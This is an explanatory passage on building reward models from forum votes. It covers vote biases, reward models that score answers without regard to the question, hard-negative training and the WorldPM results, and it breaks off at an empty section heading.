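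To check the rankings, GPT-4o, a language model, rated each answer's helpfulness after reading the question and any comments. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the eight communities described in detail, tau between the vote ranking and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share (1 + tau) / 2 of answer pairs in the same order, so GPT-4o would rate the higher-voted answer as more helpful in only 53% to 59% of pairs. Tau for the corrected ranking ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, and it matched GPT-4o's ranking better than the vote ranking did in 81% of the 120 largest communities.

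Some of the disagreement comes from GPT-4o's own mistakes. The correction can remove the advantage of a high position, but *q* still includes anything in the text that wins votes. The mismatched PDF answer would keep a high *q*, because visitors with a different problem found it helpful.

### What the posting-order rule removes

The Stanford dataset keeps only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score, so longer exposure can't explain why that comment won. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule. Suppose one comment appears at nine in the morning and gets 40 points, and another appears at noon and gets 60. The rule keeps this pair and marks the noon comment as chosen. If the scores were reversed, the rule would drop the pair, because the morning comment's lead might come from its three extra hours.

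The noon comment may have scored higher for other reasons, such as more people being online when it appeared, its first vote happening to be an upvote, or its being funnier. The rule uses only times and scores, which don't show whether either comment addresses the question. It might even favour tangents. If useful replies tend to come first and jokes later, the rule drops pairs in which a useful reply outscores a later joke and keeps those in which the joke scores higher. No one appears to have checked whether this happens.

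The rule would also do less on Stack Exchange. In the 2016 study, the answers' posting order had only a small effect once the regression included their order on the page.

### Different communities prefer different answers

Voters sometimes disagree because their tastes differ. For example, the Reddit community AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while the History community gets similar questions but has no such rule. A short anecdote might do well in History and badly in AskHistorians.

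Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters with about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 Reddit communities. They trained two sets of reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and gave only one set the community's name along with the question and answer. The name raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 63.3% to 64.5% for communities about gender and sexuality, and from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics. For science it made almost no difference, at 66.1% and 66.2%.

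They also trained models to write answers for a named community, then gave them the name of a random community from the same subject area instead. GPT-4 guessed which answer would get more upvotes in the original community. It picked the one written for the random community 41% of the time in politics and 48% in finance, where 50% would mean the name made no difference. In a separate test, human raters preferred answers from the community-aware models to those from ordinary preference-trained models by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. Most of the gain came from politics and gender, and the results for history were mixed.

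Communities do prefer different answers, but knowing the community explains only a little of how people vote. These preferences also aren't errors about relevance, since conservatives and liberals can upvote opposite answers to a question about immigration when both answers address it. A dataset that mixes communities and drops their names gives a reward model contradictory labels for such answers, even if no question-answer pair is mismatched.

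### Why a larger vote margin doesn't solve the problem

A developer who distrusts votes might keep only pairs in which one answer got far more votes than the other. Kumar and colleagues required the preferred comment to have at least twice the upvotes of the other, and Rosset and colleagues set their own cutoff. This is reasonable because a single vote can easily be due to luck.

Wang and colleagues used Stack Exchange data to test whether the margin between two answers' scores affects how well a reward model learns from them. They sorted pairs of answers into four groups, with margins of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 points, trained a reward model on each group, and compared the models on five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 70.3% for the narrowest margins, 71.3% for both middle groups and 70.7% for the widest. The effect of the margin differed between benchmarks. On RewardBench, the model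 trained on the narrowest margins scored 79.9% and the others scored 84% to 86%. On RM-Bench, that model scored highest, at 75.2%, and the one trained on the widest margins scored lowest, at 71.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the margin has no significant effect on performance.

Votes may reward answers that miss the question partly because a larger margin removes only some kinds of error. Suppose 60% of voters prefer an amusing tangent to the real answer, and each votes independently for one of the two. The tangent wins about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101. More votes make the label a more reliable record of what voters liked, so when most voters prefer the tangent, the label is more likely to be wrong about relevance. Herding makes this worse, because a hundred votes that follow the first few contain much less information than a hundred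 independent ones.

Raising the threshold also removes a lot of data. Most Stack Exchange replies have fewer than ten upvotes, so requiring a lead of 11 would exclude most pairs and leave mainly popular questions, which probably attract more visitors from search engines. The result gives little reason to accept that loss, though it doesn't settle every case. Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in score, so 2 votes against 1 fell into the same group as 102 against 101, and a rule based on ratios might work better. The benchmarks also test many abilities at once, so averaging could hide a change in how a model treats off-topic answers.

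### Votes still say something about usefulness

Votes still indicate usefulness, though these distortions make them less reliable. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that voters are subject to position bias and that popular answers get more popular, but they still treat upvotes as a sign of usefulness because earlier research found that the two generally agree.

Some of the studies of bias also suggest that votes partly reflect what an answer says. When Burghardt and colleagues averaged their workers' choices over all positions, the same answers tended to be popular whether the page showed two answers or eight, with correlations of 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. The workers must have been responding to something in the text. Voters on the real sites also favoured the answer that the asker would later accept, even before there was an acceptance mark to copy. A reward model trained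 on pairs of answers only one or two votes apart still agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The top-voted answer isn't necessarily very good, because votes only rank the answers people posted, and in some threads all of them are poor. When Rosset and colleagues asked annotators to compare the most upvoted human answers with answers from the ChatGPT of 2023, the annotators preferred ChatGPT's by 57% to 43%.

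None of these studies reports how often voters prefer a mismatched answer to one that addresses the question. Without that figure, any estimate of the harm has to rest on assumptions.

### How many pairs teach the wrong lesson

This example assumes that 10% of answers are mismatched, close to the rate that Xu and colleagues found for explanations on Reddit. If answers are paired at random, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of pairs contain one matched and one mismatched answer. The example also assumes that voters prefer the mismatched answer in 30% of these mixed pairs.

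| Type of pair | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers address the question | 81% |
| One does, and voters prefer it | 12.6% |
| One does, but voters prefer the mismatched answer | 5.4% |
| Neither addresses the question | 1% |

About one pair in 19 trains a reward model to prefer a mismatched answer to a relevant one, and more than twice as many train it to prefer the relevant one. In the remaining 82%, the two answers don't differ in relevance, so those pairs don't directly train the model to favor either kind.

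The wrong labels weaken the model's preference for relevant answers but don't reverse it. If voters chose the mismatched answer in 30% of the mixed pairs and relevance were the only difference between the answers, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when relevant answers scored ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points, above mismatched ones. At 5%, the best gap would be about 2.9 points. A preference for length or a friendly tone could outweigh a gap as small as 0.85. The model would learn to prefer mismatched answers only if voters chose them in more than half of the mixed pairs, which seems unlikely across a whole site but possible in a community that likes jokes.

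The mismatch rate determines how often the training data compares a relevant answer with an irrelevant one, but which answer the data favours depends on the voters. If only 5% of answers were mismatched, 9.5% of pairs would be mixed and 2.9% would favour the irrelevant answer, but the best gap would still be 0.85 points. If annotators labelled both answers in about 2,800 random pairs, they would find roughly 500 mixed ones at the assumed mismatch rate. That would be enough to replace the assumed 30% with a measured figure accurate to within about four percentage points.

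## Why a reward model trained on votes can ignore the question

If voters sometimes prefer an answer that misses the question, the labels are a weaker signal of relevance. But even with perfect labels, a reward model may not learn relevance. The two answers in a preference pair always share a question, so a model can often predict which one voters preferred from the answers alone.

### Two ways to reach the same loss

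Suppose someone asks, "How do I stop my cast-iron pan from rusting?" One reply explains over two paragraphs how to dry the pan on the stove and rub in a thin coat of oil. The other says, "Scrub the rust off with steel wool." Voters prefer the first, so it becomes the chosen answer. The second is a tangential answer because it covers how to remove rust but not how to prevent it.

One reward model might score answers by length and formatting, and another by how well they fit the question. Both could give the chosen answer 3 points and the rejected one 1. The gap is 2 in each case, so the Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.127 for both models. Nothing in the training pair distinguishes them. A different question does:

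| Question | Model that scores length | Model that scores fit |
|---|---|---|
| How do I stop my pan from rusting? | Oil 3, steel wool 1 | Oil 3, steel wool 1 |
| How do I get rust off my pan? | Oil 3, steel wool 1 | Oil 1, steel wool 3 |

Forum data almost never contains the second row, because people write answers for one thread and the same two answers rarely appear together in another.

A reward model's score for question *q* and answer *a* can be written as a sum of three parts:

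r(q, a) = u(q) + v(a) + w(q, a)

Here *u* depends only on the question, *v* only on the answer, and *w* on how the two go together. The *response-only reward* is *v*. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a paper on using reward models to select training data, shows that *u* cancels when training subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The differences in *v* and *w* remain, and the loss depends only on their sum.

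Once *v* has produced a large gap, training also changes *w* less. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair changes the model, is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and about 0.12 when the gap is 2. If the model learns about length first, it then learns less about relevance from pairs with long winners.

Length is an obvious cue for a reward model to pick up, because longer answers are often better. The abstract of *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people tend to prefer detailed answers, which take more words. Reward models also pick up on an overly agreeable tone, according to Lu, Yang and colleagues in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Forum votes may be especially prone to favouring length, since voters on Stack Exchange prefer answers that take up more of the page.

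A cue that is only sometimes right can't remove all of the loss, however. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time, a model that uses only which answer is longer can lower its average loss from 0.69 to 0.50 at best. To go lower, it has to learn something else, which could be relevance, another feature of the answers, or, in a large model, which particular answers won. So a reward model can ignore the question when both answers share it, but won't necessarily do so.

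### What a mismatched pair teaches

A reward model can learn relevance from a pair in which the rejected answer misses the question, as in the pan example. How much it learns depends on how else the answers differ. If the off-topic reply is a single line and the good one is two paragraphs, the model can predict the label from length alone. The pair is far more useful if the off-topic reply is longer and better written, because then relevance is the preferred answer's only advantage.

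When the chosen answer misses the question, the pair trains the reward model to score relevance lower. Suppose many readers found the thread while searching for a way to remove rust, and they voted for the steel wool answer. If the model scores the relevant answer 2 points higher, the slope of the loss is about 0.88, and this pair pushes the model about seven times as hard as a correctly labelled pair with the same 2-point lead for relevance.

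Both answers in a pair may not match the stored question because someone edited it or a script cut part of it. If the pipeline keeps only the title "Cast iron help", the model's input doesn't show that the asker wanted to prevent rust. If the asker later edits the question to say the pan is stainless steel, answers about cast iron no longer fit it. In either case, neither answer fits the stored question better, so the model can lower the loss only by learning features of the answers.

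If 10% of answers were mismatched at random, both answers would be mismatched in about 1% of pairs. Pairs where neither answer fits the question could be much more common than that, because a cut question spoils every pair in its thread. If a script spoiled 10% of the questions, and those threads were of ordinary length, about 10% of the pairs would have this problem. The labels might be good judgements of the full thread, so cleaning up the votes wouldn't help.

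### A reward model with the wrong questions

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a published reward model behaves this way in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model from 2024, and two datasets that had served as training data. For each pair of answers, they calculated the gap between the two scores with the original question, then again with other questions drawn at random from the dataset.

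The gaps stayed centred near their original values. A model that preferred one of two answers to a question about pans would, on average, prefer it by a similar amount when the question was about something else. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gap depends mostly on the answers, and that the model may therefore choose wrongly when a familiar answer appears under a new question.

This model's design makes the result harder to interpret. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that already had Bradley-Terry training, then trained small add-on layers to predict ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Another network takes only the question as input and sets the weight of each attribute. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so if one answer scores higher than another on every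 attribute, changing the weights can't reverse their order.

Most of the new training in that recipe therefore fitted ratings of single answers. The argument about shared questions doesn't apply there, because a rating gives each answer a level instead of only ranking two answers. It does apply to the frozen model underneath and to the network that sets the weights. The test shows that one strong model of its time had gaps that depended little on the question, but it can't show that pairwise training caused this, and it doesn't isolate the effect of forum votes. Dorka now labels that model an old version.

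### Splitting the gap in two

Mao and colleagues also worked out a way to measure how much of a gap comes from the answers alone. They divide it into a response-only part and a question-dependent part:

gap(q) = response-only gap + question-dependent gap(q)

Averaging each answer's score over many questions can fail to find the response-only part. In their example, one answer scores 1,000,000 for one question in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while another scores 0 for that question and 1 for all the others. The first answer averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second scores higher for 99.9% of questions. Scores for different questions also aren't on a common scale, since training leaves *u* free.

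They average the preferences instead. The response-only gap is the number *d* for which

average over questions of σ(gap(q) − d) = 1/2

Subtracting *d* leaves a question-dependent preference that favours neither answer on average but can still strongly favour one for a particular question. The condition that it favour neither on average comes from an information-theoretic principle that this preference should share no information with the model's overall preference between the two answers, and should otherwise be as informative as possible.

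The average falls steadily as *d* rises, so a *binary search* can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. For example, if the model that scores length has a gap of 2 for every question and all its scores lie between −4 and 4, the search starts with *d* between −8 and 8.

1. It tries the midpoint, 0. The average is σ(2), or 0.88, which is too high, so *d* must be above 0.
2. It tries 4. The average is σ(−2), or 0.12, which is too low, so *d* must be below 4.
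3. It tries 2. The average is exactly 0.5, and further halving closes in on this value.

The whole gap is response-only. For the model that scores how well an answer fits the question, the gap might be 2 for the original question, −2 for the question about removing rust, and 0 for two questions about mortgages. With equal weights, the search gives a *d* of 0, so the gap of 2 is entirely question-dependent. The method requires extra scores from the reward model in training, but not a second reward model.

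Each question should be weighted by how likely it is to have produced these two answers, rather than equally. These weights can be calculated if a language model wrote the answers and its probabilities are available. For other data, including forum posts, Mao and colleagues give the original question a fixed weight *p* and divide the rest equally among the sampled questions.

The choice of *p* affects the result a good deal. Suppose a model judges only how well an answer fits the question, with a gap of 2 for the original question and 0 for every unrelated one. If *p* is 0.5, the condition gives a *d* of 1, so half of the gap counts as response-only even though the model is doing what it should. If *p* is 1, the whole gap counts as response-only. They describe that extreme as a pessimistic estimate. For forum data, the response-only gap is therefore more useful for ranking pairs than for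 measuring how much a model ignores the question.

### Training first on pairs with small response-only gaps

Mao and colleagues use the response-only gap to rank pairs. At each step, their method samples pairs and calculates this gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs whose gap is below a threshold go into the next training batch. The others return to the dataset and may be selected later, though each pair can return only a limited number of times. To set the threshold, the method splits the current gaps into a low and a high group and smooths the boundary between them over successive steps.

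A small response-only gap means that the answers' general features don't explain the label, and a negative gap means that they favor the rejected answer. Training on either kind of pair must either strengthen the question-dependent part of the score or weaken an existing bias. Training on a pair with a large positive gap might only make the bias worse.

The first experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two altered versions of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In the first version, the chosen answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the model quickly learned to prefer longer answers, and the response-only gap rose for pairs where the chosen answer was longer and fell for the rest. Prioritised training kept the gap near zero, and average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two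 answers higher.

In the second version, the researchers swapped the labels on half of the pairs and added an instruction to the question in each. The instruction was to give a response "as short as possible" if the original winner was longer, and one as long as possible otherwise, so the right choice now depended on reading the question. Ordinary training gave an average of 46.4%, and the model came to prefer the answers that voters had originally rejected. Prioritised training on the same data scored 51.6%, close to the 52.0% of a model that never saw the reversed pairs.

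Both tests gave very low scores, given that guessing would get about 50%. The method can counter a bias that the researchers planted, but neither test produced a good reward model. Larger models gave better results. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy over three runs. RRM is a rival method that adds deliberately mismatched answers to the training data. RLHFlow is a public mixture of preference datasets, from which the researchers took 300,000 pairs.

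| Training data and base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Stanford pairs, Llama 3 8B | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Stanford pairs, Mistral 7B | 55% | 58% | 64% |

The lower half is the closest evidence here on forum votes, and its 9-point gain is about as large as the gain on the other data. Mao and colleagues suggest that the Stanford models score lower because the dataset is smaller and may contain more misleading preferences. On the benchmark's harder chat comparisons, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 39% to 46%, so even after prioritised training it chose the worse answer more than half the time.

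They also used the Stanford-trained reward models to improve a Llama 3 chat model's answers. When the reward model picked the best of 32 candidates, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with prioritised training. With direct preference optimisation on pairs that the reward model had selected, the figures were 30.5%, 39.5% and 40.6%. The last two are too close to separate, given the variation between runs. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the second-turn score was 6.51 with ordinary training, 7.46 with RRM and 8.03 with prioritised training.

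These gains fit the idea that response-only preferences do harm. But pairs with small response-only gaps are also often ones the model hasn't learned yet, and concentrating on those might help for that reason alone. Prioritising pairs by their total gap would separate the two effects, but the comparisons don't include a method that does this.

The method also isn't a filter for mismatched answers. An off-topic answer that won because it was long and polished would probably have a large response-only gap, so the method would hold the pair back. But if the answer won because it was a short joke, the gap might be negative, and the method would train on the pair early.

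### What an unchanged gap can hide

Pairing two answers about cast iron with a random question is an odd way to test a reward model. If the new question is about mortgages, both answers are useless, and it isn't clear how far apart their scores should be. A sensible person forced to choose might still pick the better-written one. The question about removing rust is more informative because it gives a reason to prefer the other answer, but random sampling would rarely find it.

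The gap can also stay the same even when the model's scores clearly depend on the question. Suppose the answers score 3 and 1 under their own question, and −4 and −6 under the one about mortgages. Both scores drop by 7 points, but the gap is still 2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that such shared shifts cancel out in tests like Mao and colleagues', and in their own experiment they measure the scores rather than the gap.

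In one experiment, six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored each answer in the HelpSteer2 dataset with its own question and with four wrong questions chosen at random. The average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations with the wrong questions, depending on the model. Answers scored higher with their own question than with any of the four wrong ones in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. A fixed, generic reply scored no better with the original questions than with random ones, so the drop wasn't due to the wrong questions attracting lower scores regardless of the answer.

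One of the six was ArmoRM. Dorka largely followed its design, using the same 19 attributes and a similar network to weigh them. The main figure for ArmoRM uses only its helpfulness score, but its combined score, which is closer to what QRM-Llama3-8B produces, still fell by 2.3 standard deviations. It seems likely that the model in Mao and colleagues' test also gave lower scores to answers under the wrong question, and that the gap hid this.

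Both results can be right. A reward model may detect when an answer doesn't belong to a question and still rely on length or tone to separate two answers that both belong, or two that both don't. This is fairly good news for mismatched forum pairs, because when only one answer addresses the question, the penalty falls only on the other and should change the gap between their scores.

Tangential answers are a harder case than random ones because they share the question's subject. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had a language model write three related questions for each original, all asking for something else. Scores fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. For five of the six models, the drop was clearly smaller than with random questions. For the sixth, which had the smallest drop with random questions, the two were almost the same.

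Reward models make more mistakes when the differences between questions are finer. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark, pairs each of four answers in different styles with a question written to suit it, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers. A model that ignored the question would put the same answer first every time. Three reward models from the Skywork family averaged between 65% and 70%, so they did use the question but were often wrong. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, had ranked the right question above four random ones 99% of the time in the HelpSteer2 test.

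The same model's rewards also change with details of the question that shouldn't matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only a demographic detail in the question and kept the answer the same. The model gave higher rewards when the question mentioned a white or male person. Part of this shift was the same for every answer, so it would cancel when comparing two answers to the same question. But answers also got a higher reward when paired with the version of the question they were written for, and that effect doesn't cancel.

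To isolate the effect of pairwise training, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small, 1.7-billion-parameter models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. With the Bradley-Terry loss, pairing an answer with the wrong question lowered its score by about 2.0 standard deviations, even though the training objective never compared the same answer under two questions. The drop was larger, about 2.8, in models trained to predict the answers' ratings. It was again about 2.0 in models trained to predict only 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. The ratings' information about how good each answer was therefore seems to have helped more than scoring answers one at a time.

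This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn to use the question from pairs alone. But HelpSteer2's labels come from annotators whose job was to judge each answer's helpfulness, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with forum votes. Voters may have had a different problem from the asker, and a script may have removed the part of the question that explained their choice. Either would make the question less useful for predicting the label, and length and tone relatively more useful.

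## How vote-trained reward models score off-topic answers

Two studies have trained reward models on forum votes and tested them on off-topic answers, and their results seem to disagree. Rosset and colleagues mixed each question's real answers with popular answers to other questions, and found that a small model seldom put the best answer first. Wang and colleagues found that larger models, trained on more votes, got steadily better at rejecting off-topic answers. The studies also used very different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement.

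### Popular answers to similar questions

Rosset and colleagues reason that nearly all Stack Exchange answers are more or less relevant, so a model that learns only from votes hardly ever sees one that is clearly off topic. They therefore supplied some, in the form of *hard negatives*, which are wrong answers chosen to be difficult to reject. For each question they did the following:

1. They looked up the ten most similar questions on Stack Exchange, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
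2. They left out any question so similar that it was probably a paraphrase. They set this threshold by hand.
3. They pooled the answers to the remaining questions and drew from the pool at random, in proportion to votes. An answer with 40 upvotes was four times as likely to come up as one with 10.

If someone asks how to keep a cast-iron pan from rusting, the pool might include a highly upvoted answer about removing rust from a garden fork. The average pool held about 40 answers.

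Drawing the wrong answers by votes matters because popular ones tend to be as long and well presented as the right answer, so a reward model can't rely on judging the answers without the question.

The researchers trained a model with 220 million parameters, small even for 2023, on 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. One version learned from votes alone and another from votes and hard negatives. Both trained for 16,000 steps, so the second didn't benefit from longer training. Instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, they used a margin loss:

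loss = max(0, λ − (score of better answer − score of worse answer))

Once the gap between the scores reaches λ, the loss is zero and the pair stops changing the model. For two answers from the same thread, λ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. An answer with 100 votes should therefore score at least 1 point above one with 10 votes, and an answer with 20 votes should score at least about 0.3 points above one with 10.

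### Finding the best answer among 44

The researchers tested the model on 5,500 questions it hadn't seen. Each question came with its own answers, about 3.6 on average, and 40 hard negatives. The model scored them all, and the researchers recorded where the answer with the most votes ranked.

They summarised the results as a *mean reciprocal rank*. Each question scores 1 if its best answer is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and 1/10 if it is ranked tenth. The final score is the mean over all questions, multiplied by 100. If the best answers to three questions were ranked first, fourth and twentieth, the final score would be 100 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or about 43.

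For comparison, ordering 44 answers at random would score about 10. A model that ranked every hard negative below the real answers, but ordered the real answers at random, would score 61 on questions with three real answers and 52 on questions with four.

| How the answers were ranked | Stack Exchange | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| By length | 15.0 | 6.2 |
| OpenAssistant's reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 25.0 | 12.7 |
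| StackLLaMA's reward model, 7 billion | 26.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on votes only, 220 million | 31.2 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4, shown all the answers at once | 45.5 | 39.6 |
| Trained on votes and hard negatives, 220 million | 64.3 | 54.5 |

A score of 31.2 means the vote-only model ranked the best answer first on at most 31% of the Stack Exchange questions. On ELI5, where random order would score about 9, it did little better than chance. Training with hard negatives roughly doubled the Stack Exchange score and multiplied the ELI5 score by five. Both new scores are about what a model would get by rejecting nearly all the hard negatives, so most of the gain probably comes from recognizing off-topic answers rather than from judging better between real ones.

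A larger model didn't make up for the missing training. StackLLaMA's reward model, also trained on Stack Exchange, is about 30 times as large as the small vote-only model but scored lower. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the quality of the training signal matters more than model size.

The second version had an advantage in this test because the researchers made the hard negatives for training and testing in the same way. None of the training data came from Reddit, so the ELI5 result shows that the skill carries over to another forum, but not whether it carries over to other kinds of off-topic answer, such as a joke or a reply to another commenter.

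Some of the hard negatives may not have been wrong. People preferred the top-voted answer over an answer to a related question in only 73.9% of 422 pairs, while GPT-4 preferred it in 93.1%. The annotators may have struggled with technical subjects, or the related answer may sometimes have solved the problem just as well, in which case a model that ranked it first would lose points for a reasonable choice.

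### Relevance alone didn't match human judgement

Rosset and colleagues also wanted reward models that could judge answers written by language models. They collected answers to 500 difficult research questions from GPT-4, ChatGPT and several other systems, and at least three people judged each pair of answers. The vote-only model agreed with the majority on 38.3% of the pairs, and the model with hard negatives added agreed on 34.2%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so both models tended to prefer the answer that people liked less.

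The vote-only model often gave its highest score to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model whose answers GPT-4 ranked last on average. It placed GPT-4's own answers near the bottom. The researchers think differences in style between human-written and model-written answers are part of the problem. Hard negatives can't do much about this, because they teach a model to reject answers to other questions, and the answers being scored were presumably almost all on topic.

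Results were slightly better on a second set of model-written answers, from WebGPT. Hard negatives raised agreement with human choices from 51.1% to 55.7%, but always choosing the longer answer would have given 56.7%.

Learning to recognise off-topic answers fixed only one fault of vote training, since agreement on the research questions passed 50% only when the training data also included other kinds of pairs. Agreement reached 56.5% after the researchers added pairs of ChatGPT answers, one written with search results and one without, with the one that used search results marked as better. The full mixture, which also included pairs about truthfulness, irrelevant evidence and thoroughness, brought agreement to 66.8%, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4.

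### Two test sets made from altered instructions

Wang and colleagues tested their models on off-topic answers from two other collections. The older is LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built to check whether automatic judges notice that an answer doesn't do what the user asked. It has 419 pairs of answers. In 319 of them the wrong answer tends to look better than the right one, and these adversarial pairs come in four groups:

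- **Neighbor (134 pairs).** The researchers found a similar but different instruction in the same dataset, much as Rosset and colleagues did with questions. A weak model answered the original instruction, and the wrong answer was a response to the similar one, from a stronger model or a person.
- **GPTInst (92 pairs).** GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, and ChatGPT answered it.
- **GPTOut (47 pairs).** GPT-4 wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect.
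- **Manual (46 pairs).** The researchers wrote these themselves.

They then removed the easy pairs. Four ChatGPT-based judges saw each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts, and the researchers discarded the pair if most were right. They checked and edited the rest by hand. Experts who hadn't worked on the test agreed with each other on 94% of a sample.

Reward models of the time usually chose the wrong answer on the Neighbor pairs. Two from the AlpacaFarm project chose the right answer 17.9% and 38.1% of the time, and SteamSHP, a preference model by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, did so 23.1% of the time. GPT-4 scored 64.2% with a simple prompt and 85.4% with a more elaborate one. Such mistakes are less common in ordinary use than these scores suggest, because the filter kept pairs that ChatGPT had already misjudged.

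*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) used the GPTInst method on a larger scale to make training data for judges. GPT-4 wrote a variant of each instruction whose correct answer would look like an answer to the original without being one. GPT-4 then answered the variant, and this became the wrong answer to the original. The right answer came from the weaker GPT-3.5 or from the dataset that supplied the instruction. The researchers discarded items that two existing judges both got right.

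Only 3,062 of the 8,504 items in OffsetBias are off-topic answers. In the others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original instruction with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. A model's overall score therefore depends more on detecting these faults than on detecting answers that belong to another question.

Training on off-topic pairs again improved a narrow skill. When Park and colleagues left these pairs out of a judge model's training data, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar but by less than half a percentage point on two broader tests.

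### Fifteen million pairs of votes

Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They call the result WorldPM. During training they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on LLMBar, on OffsetBias, and on a set of answers into which other researchers had inserted factual errors. On all three, and at every model size, the loss fell roughly as a power law:

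loss ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of training pairs, and a and b are positive constants. Under a power law, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same percentage. If one doubling lowered the loss by 5%, four doublings (from 1 million pairs to 16 million) would lower it by about 19%.

After training on votes alone, WorldPM's accuracy on OffsetBias was around 90%. The training data contained no hard negatives, so the votes must have carried some information about relevance, or about something else that separates the right and wrong answers in these tests.

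The researchers then fine-tuned the models on comparisons from other sources. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the roughly 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2 scored 78.87% on OffsetBias, while one that had already been through WorldPM's vote training scored 86.60%. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 83.14% without the vote training and 89.76% with it.

These figures include a correction for style, which Wang and colleagues calculate as follows:

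adjusted gap = α × (gap between the scores) + β × (difference in style)

Style means an answer's length and how many lists, headings and bold passages it has, each with its own weight in β. The researchers choose the weights that best fit the test's labels. If the wrong answers in a test tend to be longer, the formula will penalize length, and the reward model gets credit for the formula's correction. The uncorrected scores are closer to what a developer would get from the model.

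| Fine-tuning data for the 7B model | Approximate number of pairs | OffsetBias accuracy, style-corrected | OffsetBias accuracy, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 78.9% → 86.6% | 63.8% → 82.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 81.7% → 82.9% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 83.4% → 85.7% | 73.5% → 80.5% |

In each cell, the first number is without WorldPM and the second is with it. The uncorrected gain on HelpSteer2 is 18.6 points, more than twice the corrected gain of 7.7, so much of the improvement may come from relying less on length and formatting. That helps with off-topic answers that are long and polished, but it isn't the same as checking whether an answer fits the question. WorldPM also helped less when the other data was plentiful. With RLHFlow, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 87.9% without WorldPM and 87.5% with it.

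### Stack Exchange votes against Reddit and Quora votes

Before the large training run, Wang and colleagues compared three forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each and testing it on five benchmarks. In the table, PPE-Human measures agreement with people's choices between chatbot answers, and PPE-Objective uses answers that a program can check. RMB relies mainly on GPT-4's judgements, with some human checking.

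| Benchmark | Stack Exchange votes | Reddit votes | Quora votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1% | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| RMB | 76.7% | 59.5% | 66.1% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 77.0% | 69.0% |
| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 60.7% | 60.9% |

The model trained on Stack Exchange did best on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the site's stricter quality control is the reason. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the result, because a model trained only on the site's mathematics section did about as well, with 83.3% on RewardBench and 75.0% on RM-Bench. The researchers also removed pairs in which an existing reward model scored the rejected answer higher. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Quora's votes may therefore be noisier, although the filter also makes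 the data agree with the model used for filtering.

None of the five benchmarks is mainly about off-topic answers, though RewardBench includes pairs from LLMBar. The comparison supports choosing Stack Exchange as a source of votes, but it can't show how much of Reddit's lower score comes from mismatched answers and how much from jokes, taste or luck. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench went with worse results after training a language model.

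### Why the two studies seem to disagree

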